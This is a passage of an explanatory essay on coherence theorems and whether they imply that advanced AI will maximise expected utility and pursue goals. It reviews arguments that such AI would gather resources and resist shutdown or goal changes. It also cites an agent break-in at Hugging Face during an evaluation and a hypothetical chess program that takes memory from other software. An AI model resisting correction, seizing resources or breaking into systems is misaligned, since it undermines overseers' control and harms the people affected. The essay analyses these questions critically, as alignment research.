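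The rule still excludes some evaluations. Suppose one investment pays 0 in state 1 and −1 in state 2, and she values it at −0.8. Another pays 1 in state 1 and −2 in state 2, and she values it at −1.1. Both do worse in state 2, so a cautious manager should evaluate both with the highest probability of state 2 that she considers possible. The first value implies that this probability is 0.8 and the second that it is 0.7, so the rule cannot produce both values.

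Gilboa and Samuelson describe the general test as a debate between the manager and a sceptic. The sceptic combines her investments, buying some and selling others short, and tries to find a combination that, by her own evaluations, is worth more than it pays in any state. He may sell short as many investments as he likes if she has to use a single probability, but only one if she may use a set of probabilities. The first case gives a version of the Dutch book theorem. For the second, Gilboa and Samuelson prove that she can justify her evaluations with some set of probabilities if and only if the sceptic cannot find such a combination.

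In the second example, he can buy the second investment and sell three units of the first. This combination pays 1 in either state, but the manager values it at −1.1 + 3 × 0.8 = 1.3, so he wins. To criticise her three evaluations of 0.4, he would buy the second investment and sell half a unit each of the first and third. This combination costs nothing by her values and loses 0.1 in either state, but it involves selling two investments short, which this debate doesn't allow.

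One short sale is allowed because the manager's stated value for each investment is the lowest that any probability in her set gives it. So whichever investment the sceptic sells, some probability in the set gives it exactly its stated value and gives every other investment at least its stated value. Under that probability, the whole combination is worth at least as much as her stated values imply, so it can't pay less than that in every state. With two short sales, the two lowest values may come from different probabilities, and this reasoning fails.

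Her evaluations justify choosing the second investment only if she can't toss a coin between the other two. Such a toss would beat the second investment, just as the stallholder's coin toss beat newspapers worth 4. Like Wald's theorem, the test doesn't rule out bad beliefs. Gilboa and Samuelson note that some beliefs would make a pre-emptive strike on Mars the best choice. They suggest ruling out such beliefs by requiring the decision maker to accept further evaluations, which again come from outside the test.

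If we let the manager use a different probability for every investment, very little is left to test. Gilboa and Samuelson cite a result by Christopher Chambers and Federico Echenique on what remains. If the worst payoff of one investment is at least as good as the best payoff of another, she must rank the first at least as high as the second. She could rank the three investments in the first example in any order, and would fail the test only by doing something like preferring one of them to a guaranteed payoff of more than 1.

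## Whether the theorems predict how advanced AI will behave

If an observer can't call behaviour consistent without first deciding what the agent might want, coherence theorems look like a poor guide to machines whose goals nobody yet knows. Writers on AI safety have nevertheless used them this way since 2007. Their argument has four steps:

1. If no combination of utilities and probabilities fits an agent's preferences, the agent will sometimes pursue a dominated strategy.
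2. Sufficiently advanced AI will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. We can therefore represent such an AI as maximising expected utility.
4. An AI of this kind will be *goal-directed*, which means roughly that it will steer events towards some outcome. It will therefore tend to gather resources and to resist attempts to switch it off or change its goals.

The third step follows from the first two. Critics have attacked each of the others.

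### Two versions of the argument

Omohundro seems to have made the argument first, in 2007. He claimed that any system without "vulnerabilities", by which he meant ways of losing resources for no benefit, must choose by maximising expected utility. He presented this as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, derived from the absence of vulnerabilities instead of from axioms. In a later paper he assumed that an AI has goals, and argued that it would want to turn them into a utility function and then protect that function from changes.

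In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley finds several gaps in the 2007 version of Omohundro's argument. Omohundro overlooked completeness, so he treated the absence of cycles as guaranteeing a full ranking. Someone who can't rank the Fabergé egg against the wedding album lacks a full ranking even without a cycle. He also overlooked continuity, and his argument about gambles simplifies an earlier paper that assumed every von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom except independence.

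Yudkowsky begins *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* by asking why an AI would care that expected utility is popular with academics. He answers that many different theorems about avoiding waste point to the same mathematical structure, and that no rival theory has comparable support.

He has also argued for a more modest claim about how an advanced AI would look to people. Suppose an observer notices that a very capable AI is trading goods in a circle and losing a little each time. If the observer can see the mistake, the AI probably can too, and it will stop unless fixing it would take more resources than it saves. People should therefore expect not to find such mistakes, even if the AI makes others too subtle for them to notice.

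This claim is easier to believe than Omohundro's, but harder to test. An observer who sees the AI trade in a circle may suspect that they have overlooked some benefit to the AI, such as information about prices. If they can always suppose a hidden benefit, nothing the AI does will count against the claim.

### Do coherence theorems exist?

Thornley argues that none of the theorems usually cited establishes the first step. The representation theorems do not show that an agent is penalized for violating their axioms, the Dutch book theorem constrains only credences, and Wald's theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences.

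The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied by proving a small theorem, which we can restate with pizza. Suppose that for any two slices there is an amount the diner would pay to swap the first for the second, which is negative if the diner would have to be paid. Suppose also that the waiter can't make money from any series of swaps that ends at the starting slice. If the diner would pay two cents to go from mushroom to pineapple and three cents to go from pineapple to onion, the diner must demand at least five cents to go from onion back to mushroom. Otherwise the waiter could use the round trip as a money pump.

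Thornley agrees that this is a theorem, but it shows only that the diner's preferences have no cycles, not that they fit a utility function over lotteries, as the first step requires. The theorem also assumes that the diner has an exact price for every swap, which, as Shah himself pointed out, implies that the diner's preferences are complete.

Shah then accepted that there are no coherence theorems in Thornley's sense, though he thought the definition strange. Thornley counts a result as a coherence theorem only if it proves, with no further conditions, that an agent that avoids dominated strategies maximises expected utility. Shah replied that plain-English descriptions of theorems usually leave out some of the conditions, and that readers should expect this. A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* argued more bluntly that the cited theorems are real, that they are about agents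 that act coherently in some sense, and that completeness is a reasonable assumption.

The disagreement over the name is only about definitions. Wald's theorem is a coherence theorem by Arbital's definition but not by Thornley's, and both sides agree about what it proves. But Thornley is right that the first step, as its defenders usually state it, is not a theorem. If we add the condition that the agent's preferences are complete, we need a reason to expect advanced AI to meet it. The claim that an agent with incomplete preferences would lose something is not enough if the agent can avoid the loss by never taking anything worse than what it has turned down.

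Some of Thornley's critics think this policy is a patch that may fail in unusual cases, or just "coherence with extra steps". One of them expects AI trained by current methods to have coherent preferences in most ways that matter, whatever the policy could achieve in principle. This prediction may well be true, but it needs evidence about what training produces.

### Would advanced AI avoid every kind of waste?

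The philosopher Adam Bales sees some support for the second step. Developers work hard to make their systems competent, the market favours competent systems, and AI increasingly helps to improve its successors. If exploitable preferences make a system less competent, these pressures should make such preferences rarer, though Bales doubts that the pressures will eliminate them.

One reason is that successful organisations seem to survive with exploitable preferences. Companies face intense competition, yet many of their boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles like the committed democrat's. Elected governments can also cycle as one party replaces another. Bales also cites evidence that many animals come closer than humans to satisfying the axioms. A more intelligent agent notices more distinctions, so it has more preferences to keep consistent.

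Bales admits that these comparisons are only suggestive. A board's members want different things, and majority voting has advantages that could outweigh the occasional cycle. A single AI system might not face the same trade-off.

His more direct argument weighs the advantages and disadvantages of removing exploitable preferences. These preferences harm an agent only if someone makes the offers that exploit them. To exploit a cycle in an AI's preferences, someone would have to know about the cycle, want to exploit it and have the right goods to trade. Anyone that determined could probably use false information or threats instead, which work just as well against an agent that satisfies every axiom.

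Gustafsson's philosophical argument against cyclic preferences doesn't need the waiter's offers to be likely. Their likelihood matters more for forecasting, because training can remove a flaw only if the flaw shows up in some way. Bales lists what an exploiter needs, but this leaves out waste that involves no exploiter. Robert, the hospital administrator, could waste lives by dividing his budget badly even if nobody tricked him. Similarly, an AI that divides its time or computing power inconsistently would do worse at its tasks, and developers would have a reason to correct it.

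Making a system coherent takes effort that could go into something more useful, such as teaching it about financial markets. And if the system distinguishes enough possible states of the world, no computer can maximise expected utility exactly, so a real system would have to use an approximation or a cruder picture of the world.

An AI that helps to design its own successor may have another reason to keep a cycle in its preferences. Suppose it has the diner's preferences, including the one for mushroom over onion. To give the successor a consistent ranking, it might have to reverse that preference. The successor would then pay to swap mushroom for onion, which the original AI regards as paying for a worse outcome.

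Continuity raises a separate difficulty, because there is only an "almost" money pump for it. Bales imagines an AI that is designed to promote wellbeing and counts suffering in proportion to the number of people who suffer. It might treat the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, and so pay a fixed price to remove any chance of it, however small. This AI would violate continuity, but it need not be easy to cheat. If a stranger offered it infinite value for £100, it would have to consider whether the stranger was lying and whether it could do more for the same cause by spending the £100 elsewhere.

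Bales ends up with a weaker version of the second step, that advanced AI will probably come closer to maximising expected utility than it would without these pressures, especially in situations it often meets or where someone is likely to exploit it. This fits Yudkowsky's more modest claim fairly well, since the mistakes people can spot are also the ones they can exploit.

### From a utility function to a goal

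Shah's own 2018 objection is to the fourth step. Any behaviour fits some utility function over complete histories, as the rock and the pizza-throwing diner showed. Shah's examples include a robot that only twitches and an agent that always picks the option labelled "A". Neither is goal-directed in the ordinary sense, yet we can represent both as maximising expected utility. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also concludes that coherence does not logically require goal-directed behaviour.

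He supports this with a thought experiment about a world without chance, in which an AI can predict the result of everything it does. If AI is dangerous in our world, it should be dangerous there too. But the axioms about lotteries would barely apply in that world, and the theorem would imply little more than that the AI's preferences are transitive. It would be very odd if we could infer from transitivity alone that an AI will try to take over.

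Another common worry is that an AI with a slightly wrong utility function would cause a disaster. Shah replies that this depends on the kind of function. Suppose a function gives 1 to some complete histories and 0 to the rest, and by mistake it gives 1 to a history in which somebody stubs a toe. That mistake could lead to a stubbed toe, but not to a disaster. The worry makes sense for functions that represent a broad goal and get part of it wrong. Shah accepts that an AI that calculated with an explicit utility function would probably be goal-directed, because any function a designer could write down would have to be fairly simple.

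He also thinks people are likely to build goal-directed AI, partly because they want systems that get things done. He bases this prediction on facts about people, not on the theorems. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts his reasoning as technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between satisfying the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and pursuing goals.

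Training could provide such a connection. In *reinforcement learning*, a training program scores what a system does and adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. A defender of the original argument has pointed out that if the score depends on later results, a system that goes round in circles will score badly, so training will remove any preference for doing so. The defender cited the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a cybersecurity evaluation. The defender argued that agents with arbitrary preferences about each local step would have been too disorganised to do it.

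This is a good reason to expect goal-directed AI, but accepting it means accepting Shah's point, because it rests on a premise about what developers reward. A critic replied that the defender had left that premise out of earlier writings. The break-in is evidence that agents can coordinate many steps towards a result, but it is not much evidence about whether their preferences are complete or whether they would take the sure million in the Allais case.

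Even an agent with a clear goal may not seek resources in the outside world. Chess programs plan far ahead and beat every human player, but they don't try to shut down other software to free up memory. A participant in the discussion of Shah's essay offered a hypothetical counterexample, in which a program learning to play chess controls how widely it searches. Searching very widely early in a game uses up the computer's memory, so the operating system closes other programs to make room. The chess program can then search further and wins more often, so training reinforces the habit. The program thus gains resources at the expense of other software without representing that software at all.

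### Incoherence as a pressure

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that any behaviour fits some utility function but thinks Shah concludes too much from this, because a forecast doesn't have to rule anything out. If systems tend to become more coherent, and coherent systems are more often goal-directed, then the theorems are evidence about what advanced AI will be like, even though a coherent robot that only twitches remains possible.

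Grace also distinguishes behaviour that an observer could explain from behaviour that makes sense given what is going on inside the agent. In her example, an AI assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then accepts a $7 upgrade that adds morning classes, followed by a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for a membership without the morning classes, which were the reason for the upgrade.

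An observer could explain these choices by supposing that the assistant likes agreeing to offers. But suppose it actually wants the user to have a membership, to have a better one and to keep more money, and weighs these aims differently in each comparison. Then it is failing by its own standards, even if the observer's explanation fits its choices. If it can notice and correct the problem, it has a reason to do so, and its behaviour will change.

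Advanced AI systems could become more coherent even if nobody involved knows the coherence theorems. An incoherent system might correct itself, its developers might correct it, or more coherent systems might outcompete it.

Grace expects the corrections to be small. A system willing to trade red balls for blue ones at any rate from 10 to 15 blue balls per red ball is more likely to settle on a rate of about 12 than to develop a strong preference for one exact sequence of trades. The corrected system has much the same aims as before but pursues them more effectively because it wastes less. An uncorrected system is more like a company that keeps replacing its chief executive, and so may spend one month expanding into textiles and the next selling off its textile business.

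This seems right for systems that already have something like ordinary aims, but it doesn't establish how strong the pressure is. Grace points out that people still make Allais's choices after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. She also accepts that the argument may not apply to a system with only habits and nothing like preferences. One critic replied that a stronger case for coherence would not fill the main gap, the lack of a good account of goal-directedness.

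It is also unclear why an incoherent system would want to change. Suppose it is indifferent between an apple and $1, and between an apple and $2. It will swap $2 for an apple and the apple for $1. It then has a dollar less, but by its own exchange rates $1 and $2 are worth the same, so it has no reason to object. If it also prefers more money to less, its three attitudes conflict, but the theorems don't determine which one it should change. Grace leaves this question open and assumes that such systems would in practice want to reform.

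Developers have clearer reasons than the AI itself to make it coherent, because they can judge it by their own preferences. If a user refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and the AI then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the user is worse off, even if the AI's own preferences depend on the day. Pressure from developers therefore seems more dependable than any pressure the AI puts on itself. But developers can only push for coherence in what they can check, which may not include all of the system's preferences.

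### Evidence from current models

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested language models for coherent preferences in 2025. They described 500 outcomes, asked each model to choose between many pairs, and fitted a utility function that allowed for some randomness in the answers. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples of outcomes formed a cycle. Random answers would produce cycles in a quarter of triples, because two of the eight possible patterns of choice among three outcomes are cycles. The largest models' utilities for lotteries were also closer to the expected utility of the prizes than smaller models' were.

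These results are evidence of a pattern that became clearer as models grew, although the models tested are now several generations old. They are weaker evidence of completeness, because the models had to pick one outcome from each pair. When a model's answer changed with the order of the options, the researchers treated the model as indifferent, but the model could equally have had a preferential gap, which the small-improvement test could distinguish from indifference.

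Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reported in 2025 that the preferences language models expressed in surveys were highly unstable when the format changed. If a model ranks outcomes consistently within each of two formats but differently between them, each ranking may fit a utility function, but no single utility function fits both unless the format counts as part of the outcome.

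Neither kind of test measures whether a system pursues goals. A 2024 proposal tries to do this in small simulated environments. The researchers generated thousands of environments, each with ten states and four possible moves from each state. In half of them, they assigned rewards to randomly chosen moves and calculated the best policy. In the other half, they chose the policy at random. They then trained a program to tell the two kinds of policy apart. A policy's coherence score is the odds that it came from the first group, so an 80% chance gives a score of 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4.

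Policies that score highly tend to keep their options open and move toward parts of the environment with high rewards. Whether a policy often stays in place also helps predict its score. The measure avoids the triviality problem because it depends on how many reward functions a policy suits, not just on whether one exists. But the score also depends on how the researchers choose the rewards, so they still have to decide which goals are plausible. Nobody could calculate the score this way for a large language model.

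Karwowski and Douglas (2025), in *Incoherence in goal-conditioned autoregressive models*, study a different property, whether a system's choices take account of what it will do later. They turn a model that has learned to predict actions into an agent by asking which action is likely, given that the goal will be achieved. In their example, a runner in a mountain race can take a forest path, which leads to success with probability ¾, or a ridge path, which forks. One branch of the ridge path leads to certain success and the other ends in a chasm.

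The original model assumes that the runner picks at random at every fork, so it gives the ridge a ½ chance of success. The runner therefore chooses the ridge and the forest in the ratio ½ to ¾, so it takes the ridge 40% of the time. But once on the ridge, the same method leads it to take the correct branch every time. The runner underrates the ridge because it doesn't foresee that it will choose correctly there.

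We can correct this by retraining the agent on its own successful runs. The agent now succeeds every time it takes the ridge and still succeeds three-quarters of the time it takes the forest, so each round of retraining multiplies the odds of choosing the ridge by 4/3. The odds rise from 2:3 to 8:9 to 32:27, and the agent ends up almost always taking the ridge. Its overall chance of success rises from 85% towards 100%. Karwowski and Douglas prove that this kind of retraining lowers incoherence, as they define it, and improves results.

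The proof supports part of Grace's case, since it describes an ordinary training method that makes an agent plan better around its own future behaviour. But the reward supplies the goal from the start, so the result can't explain where goals come from. It also doesn't concern completeness or independence, and the numerical checks use toy environments.

In a 2026 paper on whether advanced AI will fail by pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess", Alexander Hägele and colleagues used "incoherence" in yet another sense. They gave each model the same task many times and divided its errors into *bias*, which is the same on every attempt, and *variance*, which changes from one attempt to the next. Incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance. They found that this share grew as models spent longer reasoning and acting, and in several settings it was higher for larger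 models. They concluded that failures of future AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

However, variance can make up a larger share of a model's error even when its answers vary less. Suppose the right answer to a question is 100. One model's answers average 90 with a variance of 100, so its expected squared error is 10² + 100 = 200, and half of that is variance. A better model's answers average 98 with a variance of 12. Its expected squared error is 2² + 12 = 16, but three-quarters of that is variance, so it counts as more incoherent.

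The measure also doesn't show whether a model can be money-pumped. A model that paid the waiter's penny on every attempt would have no variance, and so would count as perfectly coherent. A model with a preferential gap between two good options might pick a different one each time and never lose anything, but if the test accepted only one as correct, this variation would add to its measured incoherence.
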